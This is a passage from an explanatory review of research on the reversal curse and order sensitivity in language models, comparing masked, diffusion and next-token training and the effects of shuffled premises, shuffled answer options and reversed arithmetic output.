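Kitouni and colleagues compared several training objectives on the same data. Their simplest task is like memorising a phone book. Each entry pairs a key with a value, both short runs of tokens that appear in no other entry. The models trained on all the entries and on sample questions about some of them, then answered new questions in both directions, from key to value and from value to key.

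| Training objective | Gives the value for a key | Gives the key for a value |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0% |
| Next token, with token-reversed copies added | 100% | 0% |
| Masked, fixed share hidden | 21% | 22% |
| Masked, random share hidden | 100% | 100% |

Reversed copies didn't help because they also scrambled the keys, the same problem that Golovneva and colleagues had with long names. Swapping the key and value while keeping each intact solved the task.

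The researchers used a different kind of network for each objective, which could have made the comparison unfair. But they also ran all the objectives on a single network and found consistent results, so the difference on this task comes from the objective.

A model could also pass this test by assuming that every relation works both ways. To rule this out, Kitouni and colleagues used chains of three items, A ⇒ B ⇒ C, and asked what comes after B and what comes before it. A model that ignored the direction of the arrow couldn't choose between A and C. The model trained with a random share of tokens masked answered every question correctly. The model trained on next-token prediction with reversed copies, this time with each item intact, got only about 54% right in either direction and gave the item from the wrong side 44% of the time. Reverse training can therefore cause false reversals, but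 simply marking the reversed copies with a delimiter removed these errors completely.

### Why the share of hidden tokens matters

Most names have several tokens. Suppose a name and the phrase linked to it have four tokens each. To be trained to produce the whole name from that phrase, a model needs an example in which all four tokens of the name are hidden and all four tokens of the phrase are visible. The whole name must be hidden because seeing "Uriah", for example, would make "Hawthorne" easier to guess. If training hides each token with a probability of 15%, the usual rate for BERT, this happens about once in 3,800 readings of the sentence (0.15⁴ × 0.85⁴).

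The random version draws a new rate r between 0 and 1 for each reading. The probability is then

$$\int_0^1 r^4 (1-r)^4 \, dr = \frac{4!\,4!}{9!} = \frac{1}{630}$$

which is six times as high. A fixed rate of 85% is no better than 15%. It usually hides the whole name, but it hides the clue as well.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed rate of 40% would produce the right combination about once in 300 readings, more often than the random rate does. Yet Kitouni and colleagues tried fixed rates of 15%, 40% and 85%, and all three gave lower and more erratic results than the random rate. Their other reason is that a model trained at only one rate has had little practice with most stages of writing an answer. It fills in the answer token by token, starting with all of it hidden and ending with almost all of it visible.

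Even with a random masking rate, models learn the reverse direction slowly. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on biographies of 10,000 invented people, in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li, and asked for the full name of the person born on a given date. Next-token training scored 0%, and masked training with a random rate scored 68%. After the masked model could give everyone's birth date, its reverse accuracy kept rising for many times as many passes through the data as learning the dates had taken. The researchers suspect that training rarely produced the combination of hidden and visible tokens that this question requires.

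The advantage shrinks on real text. Kitouni and colleagues built a test from Wikipedia passages, with forward questions that follow the order in which a passage mentions two entities and reverse questions that go against it. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch. The next-token model correctly answered 14% of the forward questions and 4.3% of the reverse ones, while the model trained with a random masking rate answered 11% and 7.9%. Mistral 7B, a much larger next-token model pretrained on ordinary text, reached 21% and 5.2% after fine-tuning, which barely improved its reverse score.

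Masked training nearly doubled the small models' reverse accuracy and lowered their forward accuracy by three points, but they still got 92% of the reverse questions wrong. Kitouni and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the objective. Predicting one token ahead is much easier than predicting the last word of a novel from a few scattered passages, and a model that trains on every combination spends much of its time on the harder kind of prediction.

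### LLaDA and the Chinese poems

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, tried this kind of training on a much larger scale. They built LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters, and trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each text, the training program picks a number t between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token with probability t. The loss is

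$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over texts, values of t and choices of which tokens to hide. Dividing by t makes up for the fact that a lightly masked text contains fewer predictions. In each round of writing, LLaDA predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and masks the rest again.

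Nie and colleagues tested reversal in models, without further training, on 496 pairs of adjacent lines from famous Chinese poems. They asked the models for either the next line or the preceding one.

| Model | Next line | Preceding line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

On the reverse task, LLaDA leads Qwen2.5, an open next-token model of similar size, by about 22 poems, which could easily be chance. Nie and colleagues' conclusion that LLaDA beats both next-token models by a large margin on this task is therefore too strong. They also conclude that LLaDA breaks the reversal curse, but its gap between the two directions is small mainly because it does so much worse on the forward task.

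The results do suggest that once LLaDA has learned a poem, direction matters much less than it does for the other models. Its reverse score is 87% of its forward score, compared with 41% for GPT-4o and 50% for Qwen2.5. But we can't tell from this test whether the objective is responsible, because LLaDA also has no causal mask and learned from different data.

However, an earlier study by members of the same group suggested that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as next-token training to predict text equally well. Nie and colleagues reply that such figures aren't strictly comparable, since diffusion training only gives a bound on the probability of a text, and that performance on actual tasks matters more. On standard benchmarks, LLaDA roughly matched Llama 3 8B. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which presents a successor to LLaDA, acknowledges that the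 original remained behind strong next-token models such as Qwen2.5. Ordinary models also save computation when they run by reusing results from earlier tokens, and LLaDA can't use the standard method for doing this.

### Filling gaps with an ordinary model

The benefits of masked training may not require a diffusion model. Pan, Hahami and colleagues tested this in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (2025), keeping the causal mask and the next-token loss. They put each training text in the prompt with a random selection of its tokens hidden, and trained the model to write out the whole text.

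For example, the prompt might contain "[blank] is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'", and the answer would be the complete sentence. Because the title is in the prompt when the model has to write "Uriah", the model learns to predict the composer from the piece while still reading only from left to right. Each new selection of hidden tokens creates a different training example from the same fact.

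Pan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on three kinds of new information: Berglund and colleagues' invented people, biographies of another 100 invented people, and 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. The table shows the results for LLaDA and for Llama 3.1 8B, a next-token model of the same size. The scores measure the share of the right answer's words that appear in the reply, so a reply that gives half of a name gets half the credit.

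| Model and training | Invented people (name first), forward / reverse | Biographies, forward / reverse | Wikipedia articles, forward / reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary, one wording | 37.4% / 0.0% | 12.1% / 0.2% | 37.7% / 28.2% |
| Llama, ordinary, many wordings | 91.0% / 0.4% | 96.2% / 0.1% | 68.5% / 39.6% |
| Llama, masked exercises, one wording | 65.8% / 94.9% | 97.1% / 59.8% | 98.0% / 93.0% |
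| LLaDA, one wording | 87.3% / 91.3% | 89.2% / 69.6% | 90.8% / 77.8% |

Paraphrases that kept the order of the information made a large difference to the forward scores and almost none to the reverse scores on invented people. Paraphrases of the Wikipedia articles that also rearranged the information raised Llama's reverse score from 39.6% to 62.8%. Masked exercises did better still, without any paraphrases. They also did far better than reverse training with names kept intact, which reached only 12.5% on reverse questions about name-first people. Golovneva and colleagues had reported 89.7% for that method with a different model and scoring.

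Llama still has a causal mask and generates text from left to right, so neither causes the reversal curse by itself. The next-token loss doesn't cause it either, if the prompt contains the second half of a fact when the model has to predict the first. Ordinary training lacks practice at predicting the first half from the second.

Coda-Forno and colleagues used the same method with less success. Their left-to-right model, Gemma 3 4B, did about half as well as BERT on the invented celebrities. It scored 16.7% on reverse questions about nonsense words, such as what glon are less dangerous than. BERT, with less than a tenth as many parameters, scored 60.2% with its usual masked training. The two models differ in much more than their objective, but the comparison suggests that masked exercises don't always work as well as they did for Pan and colleagues.

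### Where diffusion models still fail

Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on facts stated in only one order, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. One dataset covered real celebrities and their parents, and another, T-REx, contained more varied facts about people and things.

| Model | Parent to child, forward / reverse | Child to parent, forward / reverse | T-REx, forward / reverse |
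|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (masked diffusion) | 76.7% / 48.3% | 87.7% / 43.7% | 92.3% / 81.5% |
| Dream 7B (masked diffusion) | 62.0% / 50.0% | 83.0% / 54.0% | 83.0% / 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (next-token) | 89.9% / 0.5% | 89.0% / 1.4% | 89.8% / 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B (next-token) | 99.0% / 3.0% | 100.0% / 1.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% |

The diffusion models did far better in reverse than the next-token models, but not as well as they did forwards. Comparing Dream with Qwen2.5 is especially useful because Dream's developers made it by retraining Qwen2.5 as a diffusion model. Dream reverses about half of the family facts, while Qwen2.5 reverses almost none. Jeon and colleagues suggest that Dream's uneven results may be left over from its earlier left-to-right training.

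*DiffER* reports less encouraging results. It first trained LLaDA with its normal masked objective for three passes over 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B". It then trained the model for 50 passes over questions and answers about the same facts, always in the form "A's parent is whom?" with the answer B. Afterwards, LLaDA correctly answered 92% of questions worded "Who is A's parent?", but only 46.7% of "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% of "Whose parent is B?".

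The paper proposes three causes. The first is that the model fills in a long name in pieces and may get one of them wrong, as when LLaDA wrote "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn". Such partly wrong names made up 27% of the errors. The second is that the data contain each fact in one direction only. The third is that the data rarely include statements of how one relation implies another, for example that A is B's child if B is A's parent. As evidence for the third cause, accuracy fell to 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which still gives A and asks for B.

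That last result makes it hard to attribute the other low scores to direction. Rewording a forward question lowered the score more than asking "Who is B's child?", which reverses the fact. A second dataset, on companies and their chief executives, better separates the effect of rewording from that of direction. A is the company and B is its CEO, and the first stage again stated every fact with A first.

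| Question used in the second stage | Test gives the company, asks for the CEO | The same, reworded | Test gives the CEO, asks for the company | The same, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A's CEO is whom?" | 83.7% | 77.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| "B is CEO of what?" | 0.2% | 0.1% | 88.0% | 84.0% |

In the first row, rewording the question lowers the score by six points, and reversing it lowers the score to nearly zero. The second row shows the same collapse on questions that follow the order of the first-stage text, although the first row alone looks like the reversal curse in its original form. LLaDA had repeatedly processed statements that put the company before its CEO, but it still couldn't name the CEO after training on the opposite question.

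The second stage therefore seems to determine which direction works. It hides only the answer, so it trains the model to predict B from A but not A from B, as next-token training does for a forward fact. The first stage could have taught both directions, but three passes may have been too few for LLaDA to store the facts. *DiffER* shows that a diffusion model can develop a severe reversal curse when its fine-tuning asks for facts in only one direction. This matters in practice because developers commonly fine-tune on questions and answers in this way, but the result doesn't show that masked training on plain text leaves the curse in place.

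The paper's fix had little effect. It hides whole names at once, so that the model can't infer a name from a visible part of it, and adds 200 reversed facts and 200 exercises in filling in the inverse relation. Accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose from 46.7% to 49.8%, and accuracy on "What is B's company?" rose from 0.3% to 2.9%.

### One stored fact or two?

A model that answers in both directions might store a fact once, in a form that works both ways, as we would expect from the binding account, or it might store two facts. Two research groups seem to disagree about this. Jeon and colleagues argue that the two word orders share storage, while Coda-Forno and colleagues find what look like separate entries.

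Jeon and colleagues start from a gap in the usual explanation. Masked training on "A is B" gives a model practice at filling in "[blank] is B", but a reverse question requires it to fill in "B is [blank]". Although the answer to both is A, the objective alone doesn't explain why practice on one prompt should help with the other.

In their one-layer model, both prompts use the same stored link from B to A, Y_(A,B), and only the attention that the blank gives to B depends on word order. In an example with the same six tokens as before, A to F, all the links start at zero and the blank attends only to B. One training step of size 1 on "[blank] is B" raises the link from B to A to 0.833 and lowers the links from B to the other tokens to −0.167. The probability of A rises from 0.167 to 0.352, as it did for the forward prediction in the next-token table. "B is [blank]" uses the same links, so if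 the blank again attends only to B, the probability of A is also 0.352. If the blank gives B only half its attention, and the rest goes to tokens that do not raise any answer above the others, the probability is 0.248, still well above chance.

Jeon and colleagues prove the general version. For a small training step of size η that updates only the links from B, the loss on the reversed prompt changes by approximately

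$$-\eta\,\alpha_{\text{fwd}}\,\alpha_{\text{rev}}\,\langle p_{\text{fwd}} - e_A,\; p_{\text{rev}} - e_A \rangle$$

Here α_fwd and α_rev are the attention to B in the trained and the reversed word order, p_fwd and p_rev list the model's probabilities for every token in each case, and e_A is a list with 1 for A and 0 for everything else. The angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. The total is always positive, because in both prompts the model gives A too little probability and the other tokens too much. Training on one word order therefore always helps the other, provided the blank attends to B in both. The theorem does not predict the model's final accuracy.

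To test this, the researchers trained one-layer models on sequences containing a lowercase letter, its uppercase partner and zeros as padding. The lowercase letter always came first in training, as in "d0D", so the models never saw "D0d". In the test, the uppercase letter came first and the models had to supply the lowercase one. With sequences of ten tokens, the masked model got 43.1% right and a next-token model got none right.

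With the same objective, the result depended strongly on how the network represented position. Older transformers often add position information to each token's representation, so B in second place can support different answers from B in fifth place. Reverse accuracy with this method was only 11.5%. The 43.1% came from RoPE, which most current models use and which changes attention but not the stored links. With ALiBi, which only adds an amount based on distance to the attention score, accuracy was 99.8%. Masked training provides the link from B to A, but the network determines how well the model can use it in a new word order.

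Coda-Forno and colleagues' simplest dataset consists of three-token facts such as "A > B", which has the reverse "B < A". Unlike Jeon and colleagues, they included most facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that the relations are reversible, and tested reversal on the rest. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% when training never hid the source A. They also tried the opposite, hiding A and the relation but never B. The model then scored 0% on "A > [blank]", even though it had learned the fact in this order and B had been visible in every training example. It hadn't learned to produce B because it had never had to predict it. The mechanism that causes the reversal curse can evidently make a model fail at a forward question too.

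Their evidence for separate entries includes the large distance between the internal states from which a model answers the two questions. These states must differ somewhat, since one has to produce B and the other A. But questions about two facts concerning the same source also have different answers, and in the left-to-right model the states for those questions were closer together than these two.

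These findings conflict much less than they seem to. Jeon and colleagues describe sharing between two word orders, "[blank] is B" and "B is [blank]", which both require the model to predict A from B. Coda-Forno and colleagues compare predicting A from B with predicting B from A. In Jeon and colleagues' model, these two predictions depend on different links, Y_(A,B) and Y_(B,A), so hiding only B would train Y_(B,A) and leave Y_(A,B) unchanged. The model would therefore also fail reverse questions if training never hid the source. Both papers are consistent with a model that stores two links for each fact and can use each link in more than one word order.

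Kitouni and colleagues offer some evidence of a closer connection. When they plotted the internal representations from the task with three-item chains, the random-rate model's points seemed to form shifted copies of one another, including the points for items it had never been trained on backwards. The next-token model's points formed disconnected groups. A consistent shift could connect a fact to its reverse. But a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence, and Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for such a shift with a classifier and didn't find one.

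The two accounts differ on false reversals. If B supports A regardless of position, a model that has learned "femp are more dangerous than glon" might complete "glon are more dangerous than [blank]" with "femp". Coda-Forno and colleagues tried this on the models that had learned to reverse facts, and none ever gave that answer, so the models must store more than an association between two names. Jeon and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't explain how a model learns what an inverse relation means or when reusing a link would be a mistake.

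In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (October 2026) traced how LLaDA recalls facts. They hid both the subject and the object of a sentence, so that the model could no longer give the right object, and then restored parts of its internal state from a run in which the subject was visible. Restoring the first nine layers recovered about 94% of the right object's lost probability. In the first layer, attention copies the wording of the relation into the position of the visible name, and the next eight layers use this mixture to look up the fact. In our example, the model would look up "glon" together with "more dangerous than" rather than "glon" alone, which would explain why the false reversal doesn't occur.

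Guo, Mao and Guo then changed individual facts by editing LLaDA's weights in these early layers. They first edited only the forward direction, so that the model would name a new object when given the subject. The edit worked for 95.5% of the original prompts, but accuracy on reverse questions about the new facts rose only from 22.4% to 22.5%. Adding a separate edit for the reverse direction raised reverse accuracy to 42.0%, and basing both edits on several versions of the sentence with different words hidden raised it to 63.2%. Dream showed the same pattern, with reverse accuracy of 20.3% before editing, 20.1% after a forward edit and 83.6% after the full set of edits.

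The forward edit did raise scores on reverse tests that required a judgement instead of a name, by eight points for LLaDA and 14 for Dream. If both names are in the prompt, a model can check the statement in the forward direction, as in multiple choice, so these gains don't require a reverse link.

These edits support the view that diffusion models store the two directions separately. On a reverse question, the forward edit activates at 8% of its full strength on average, compared with 56% once the reverse edit is in place. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in some of their small next-token models, where editing a fact about a husband usually also changed the answer about his wife. The clearest case so far of one stored fact working in both directions comes from a model trained only to predict the next token.

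## Why do answers depend on the order in which things are written?

The reversal curse concerns facts stored in a model's weights, but order can also matter when the prompt contains everything the model needs. A model may solve a logic problem and then fail the same problem with its premises shuffled, or pick a different answer when someone rearranges the options. The order of the model's own output matters too. When adding numbers, for example, we work out the leading digit last, but it comes first in the answer. Discussions of order often include the finding that models do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, though this has nothing to do with position. Researchers have linked all of these effects to next-token prediction, but they have different causes.

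### Shuffled premises

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested models on logic problems that used nonsense words. Each problem gave facts such as "Alice is fum" and rules such as "If fum, then wozz", and asked for a step-by-step proof of a conclusion. A proof counted as correct only if every step was valid. They generated 200 problems for each proof length from 4 to 12 rules. They presented each problem in five orders, with 0, 5 or 10 irrelevant rules added, which made 27,000 prompts.

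The forward order lists the rules in the order the proof uses them, and the backward order is the reverse. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of rules that are in proof order minus the share that are reversed, so it is 1 for the forward order, −1 for the backward order and about 0 for an order unrelated to the proof. The table shows how many proofs were correct among those that needed 12 rules and had no irrelevant rules in the prompt.

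| Model | Forward (1) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Backward (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed. When the next rule didn't apply yet, they often invented the fact it required. Invented facts made 8.5% of PaLM 2-L's proofs wrong when the rules were in forward order and 30% when they were in backward order.

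Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 school maths problems. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of a typical reordering, because the researchers used a program that tried different orders until a model failed, and could then adopt that order if it left the answer unchanged. Many errors occurred when a problem described events out of order. In one problem, a man spends half of his remaining banknotes, and the text mentions only at the end that he had already lost some on the way home. Writers mostly describe events in the order they happened, so a reader who assumes that order will usually be right.

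Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause could be the autoregressive design, the training objective or the training data, but they didn't test any of these. Their results do show that writing from left to right doesn't determine which orders are hard. GPT-4-turbo did about as well on the backward order as on any shuffled one, while PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved further from that of the proof. An unusual order can even reduce errors. According to *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises made most of the models tested less likely to commit fallacies that people also commit, and it often has the same effect on people.

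Newer models seem less sensitive to shuffling, though the best recent measurement uses an easier test. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models premises such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in random order, for queues of up to 1,024 people, then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. Reshuffling the premises changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. But the test compares random orders only with each other, not with the order of a proof, and models can answer the question from a single premise about someone at the end of the queue.

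Rewording the premises mattered more than reordering them. When Jiang and Zhai also reversed the wording, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", accuracy fell by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal thinking. Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 93.1% to 70.9%, with the premises in the same order. It answered "yes" to 78% of the left–right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

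Thinking nearly removed these differences. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original wording was 77.1% without thinking and 99.9% with high effort. With high effort, it also scored 99.4% on the reworded and reshuffled versions. The gap returned in a separate test with 2,048 people, which also presented the premises differently. There, high-effort accuracy was 94.0% on the original versions and 65.0% on the altered ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) also reports that clause order significantly changed reasoning models' accuracy on every type of logic puzzle tested, and that shuffling the clauses improved accuracy on one type.

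### Shuffled answer options

The order of options in a multiple-choice test can greatly affect a model's performance. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found performance gaps of roughly 13% to 85% between orders and attributed them to cases where the model is unsure which of its top choices is right. It also cites Zheng and colleagues, who traced part of the problem to a preference for particular labels, such as the letter A. That preference isn't strictly an order effect, because it would remain if the labels appeared elsewhere.

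Small models often change their answers when the options are reordered. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, gave two Qwen3 models 1,200 four-option questions, with the options for each question in eight different orders. The model with 0.6 billion parameters changed its answer at least once on 77% of the questions, and the model with 1.7 billion did so on 55%. Averaging each model's probabilities over four orders raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 67.4% to 71.2% for the larger. The averaging cancels a preference for one position and leaves the part of the probabilities that depends on what the options say.

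The bias is smaller in the strongest models, and its direction varies. In *PerSo* (2026), which asks models to choose between two persuaders, 12 of 15 models chose the first option 45% to 58% of the time, but the other three chose the second at least 60% of the time. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found no clear preference for or against the first option in GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse on video questions. But in 21 of 22 combinations of model and test, including those with the strongest models, the model chose the last option too rarely.

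A model whose answer depends on order is not necessarily guessing. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original research design with a version that contained a planted flaw, and they often chose the original when the designs appeared in one order but not the other. In these cases, Claude Opus 4.6's explanation for its correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time. The model could evidently find the flaw, but whether it found it or acted on it depended on which design came first.

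### What a causal mask does to early premises

Suppose a prompt contains "A is true", "If A then B" and "If B then C", in that order. The model can infer that B is true by the end of the second sentence and that C is true by the end of the third. If the sentences come in the reverse order, the model processes "If B then C" before anything in the prompt implies that B is true, and the causal mask prevents it from revising its state at that position later.

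Later positions can still use every premise, so no information is lost. But the model then has to assemble the whole chain at the end of the prompt, within a limited number of layers, or write it out step by step. When it writes a step, it can use all the premises and the previous conclusion. This account fits the benefit of the forward order and explains why thinking helps. It doesn't explain why GPT-4-turbo and PaLM 2-L differed on the other orders, and none of these studies tested it by removing the mask.

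Early positions also have more readers. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, define the "positional privilege" of position j as the total attention it receives from itself and all later positions. If every position spreads its attention evenly over the text it can see, then in a text of n tokens this comes to

$$\Phi(j) = \sum_{i=j}^{n} \frac{1}{i}$$

for each layer. In a four-token text, the four positions receive 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25, so the first receives about eight times as much attention as the last.

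### Are order effects unavoidable?

Wu and colleagues claim to prove that a causal mask makes a bias towards early information inevitable. They assume that at least one position gives some attention to an earlier one, that no position attends to a later one, and that the model's output depends on both the content and the position of tokens. They conclude that, for any such model, there is some text whose reversal changes the probability of some output.

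This conclusion is much weaker than it sounds. It covers any change in the output, so a model that favours the last option also counts as having a "primacy bias". It also covers desirable changes, since a good model should respond differently to "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". And it follows almost entirely from the third assumption, because if the output depends on position, moving tokens around will sometimes change it, whether or not the model has a causal mask.

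The step that does use the mask is faulty. Wu and colleagues argue that an earlier position always receives more total attention than a later one, but their proof treats the attention the two positions receive from the rest of the text as equal. If the second of three tokens attends only to itself and the third attends only to the second, the first position receives a total of 1 and the second receives 2, even though this pattern satisfies the paper's assumptions about attention. A trained network can learn to attend mostly to recent text, so the mask alone doesn't determine which end of a prompt has more influence.

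Their experiments are more informative than the theorem. They asked 12 language models, from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, for numerical estimates, and put an irrelevant number in one of the eight sentences before each question. The number shifted the estimates more when it came earlier. The effect is real in those models, but they all process text from left to right, so the experiments can't show whether the mask caused it.

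A network can also treat positions unequally internally and still answer correctly. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, had 16 small models follow chains such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 through shuffled lists of rules. Models that solved more of these problems had internal states that distinguished the orders more clearly, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.86. The correlation became inconclusive for the longer chains after Tao controlled for model size, and it doesn't show that distinguishing the orders helps models solve the problems.

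### Decision models and the mask

Laya is a decision model, which picks from a list of options in a single pass instead of writing an answer. It reads in both directions, and most of its 421 million parameters belong to ModernBERT, an encoder without a causal mask. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) gave Laya 951 questions with the options in several orders, and it changed its answer to 25.8% of all the questions and 19.7% of the English ones. Its accuracy was 77.1% when the right option came first and 67.0% when it came last.

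Khan and L also tested Gemma 4 31B, an ordinary language model, on three of the question sets. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

| Question set | Items | Laya | Laya, fine-tuned with shuffled options | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failures, 5 options | 82 | 31.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Sentiment, 3 options | 106 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| JSON tickets, 3 options | 58 | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

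Only the hardware questions show a clear difference, where the percentages represent 26 items and two. On the other sets, the models differ by one item and three. Gemma also has more than 70 times as many parameters as Laya, and it answered 96.6% of the hardware questions correctly, compared with Laya's 62.2%. Laya's answers changed mostly when its confidence was low. Across all 951 questions, 54% of its answers changed in the least confident third, compared with 8% in the most confident third. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reading in both directions makes order effects worse, but it does show that they can be large in a model without a causal mask.

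Laya's answers depend on the order of the options at least partly because of its training. By default, its training program lists the options in a fixed order, so the model can learn to favour certain positions. Fine-tuning on 2,818 new questions reduced the share of answers that changed with the order from 25.8% to 11.4%, and shuffling the options in those questions reduced it to 7.2%. Khan and L then changed the layout so that every option started at the same position number and couldn't attend to the others. Only 0.5% of the answers then changed, so most of the remaining effect came from how the model encodes position.

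The same idea also works in a model with a causal mask. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) turned Qwen3-1.7B, a next-token model, into a decision model by replacing its output layer with one that scores options. Averaged over seven test sets, its accuracy was 67.9%, but it answered only 57.5% of the questions correctly in every option order they tried. They then trained a version with tree attention, in which each option can attend to the question and its own earlier tokens but not to the other options. This version also scored 67.9%, and its answers never depended on the order of the options.

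Wu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much computation it takes to remove the bias by averaging a model's predictions over every possible order. Ten options would require 3,628,800 passes. The theorem covers only this method, but they also claim that nobody can eliminate order effects without either doing that much computation or giving up the causal mask. Tree attention is a counterexample to this claim, at least for answer options, because it needs only one pass and still stops every position from drawing on later ones. It suits answer options because they are separate alternatives. Isolating premises from one another in this way would stop the model from combining them as it reads.

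Shuffling during training helped Liu and colleagues' model much less than it helped Laya. The right answers in their training data were already spread evenly over all positions, so the model couldn't have learned its preferences from an uneven spread. Correcting for a general preference for certain positions didn't help, which suggests that the order changes how the model processes each question.

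The researchers also tested ten existing decision models, and all were sensitive to order. When they counted only questions answered correctly in every order, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options but only 44.2% with 151. This measure exaggerates the effect of a longer list, because they tried as many orders as there were options. With 151 options, a question counted as a failure if the model got it wrong in just one of 151 orders.

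### Writing the last digit first

With arithmetic, the order of the output matters. Here is the usual method for 378 + 256 = 634.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8 + 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 + 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 + 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

A model that writes the sum "634" has to begin with the 6. That digit depends on the carry from the tens, which depends on the carry from the ones, so the model must in effect do the whole sum before it writes anything. Changing the ones digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. For example, 378 + 621 is 999, but 378 + 622 is 1000. If the model writes the answer backwards, as "436", each digit depends only on the two digits in its column and a carry. The carry doesn't appear in the answer, but the model can work it out from the previous column and the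 digit it has just written.

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports that a small transformer trained on sums in the usual format levelled off at slightly over 85% accuracy, even with 10,000 examples. The same model learned to add three-digit numbers perfectly when the training answers began with the last digit. The network and the next-token objective stayed the same, so neither prevents a model from learning addition. The difficulty comes from writing left to right in a number system that puts the leading digit first.

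Teacher forcing may add to the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the model receives the leading digits during training and can use them to narrow down the later ones. For example, if two random single-digit numbers add up to 10 or more, the last digit of the sum is 0 in 20% of cases and never 9. If the sum is below 10, the last digit is 0 in only 2% of cases and 9 in 18%. A model can therefore use a shortcut to predict the later digits better without adding. They found a related shortcut in their path-finding puzzle, where writing the path backwards also helped.

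Reversing the answer makes an easier method of addition available to a model, but it doesn't determine how the model learns that method. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers learned to add four numbers at a time. They didn't master the digits in the human order, from last to first, whether they wrote the answer forwards or backwards.

A similar problem arises when a prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) found that autoregressive models did significantly worse with this order, while masked diffusion models mostly kept their accuracy. An autoregressive model must write its answer before any of the reasoning, whereas a diffusion model can fill in the reasoning first, even though it comes later in the text. Left-to-right writing is clearly part of the cause here, though a developer can avoid the problem by asking for the reasoning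 first.

### Learning a language backwards

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that models trained on reversed text did slightly worse than otherwise identical models trained on forward text, and the gap mostly grew with model size. In French, the backward model's final loss was 0.15% higher with five million parameters and 2.65% higher with 405 million. In English, the gap reached only 0.76%, and the smallest backward model did slightly better than its forward counterpart. Retraining the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, on reversed text made no difference.

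To explain the gap, the researchers begin by comparing multiplication with factorisation. They trained models on 100 million examples, each containing two prime numbers below 100,000 followed by their product. The forward model learned to multiply the primes, though imperfectly. The backward model, which received the product first, gained less than one bit of information about the larger prime, even though the product determines both primes.

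Ordinary prose contains few products of primes, so Papadopoulos and colleagues propose a more general version of the argument. If each part of the later text depends on only a few parts of the earlier text, working back from later to earlier usually involves many more parts at once. They trained models on artificial languages made of strings of bits, and the models learned simple forward rules more easily than the complicated rules that reverse them. They suggest that human languages favour the forward direction because people have to learn them by listening in that order. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on real language.

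The gap is also small in practice. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained forwards and backwards on twenty years of neuroscience papers. The backward models predicted the text less well at all three sizes, but performed about as well on a benchmark of neuroscience findings. The average gap can be small even when a model fails badly on particular facts, because few tokens in a text require the model to recall a name from a description.

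### Likely answers

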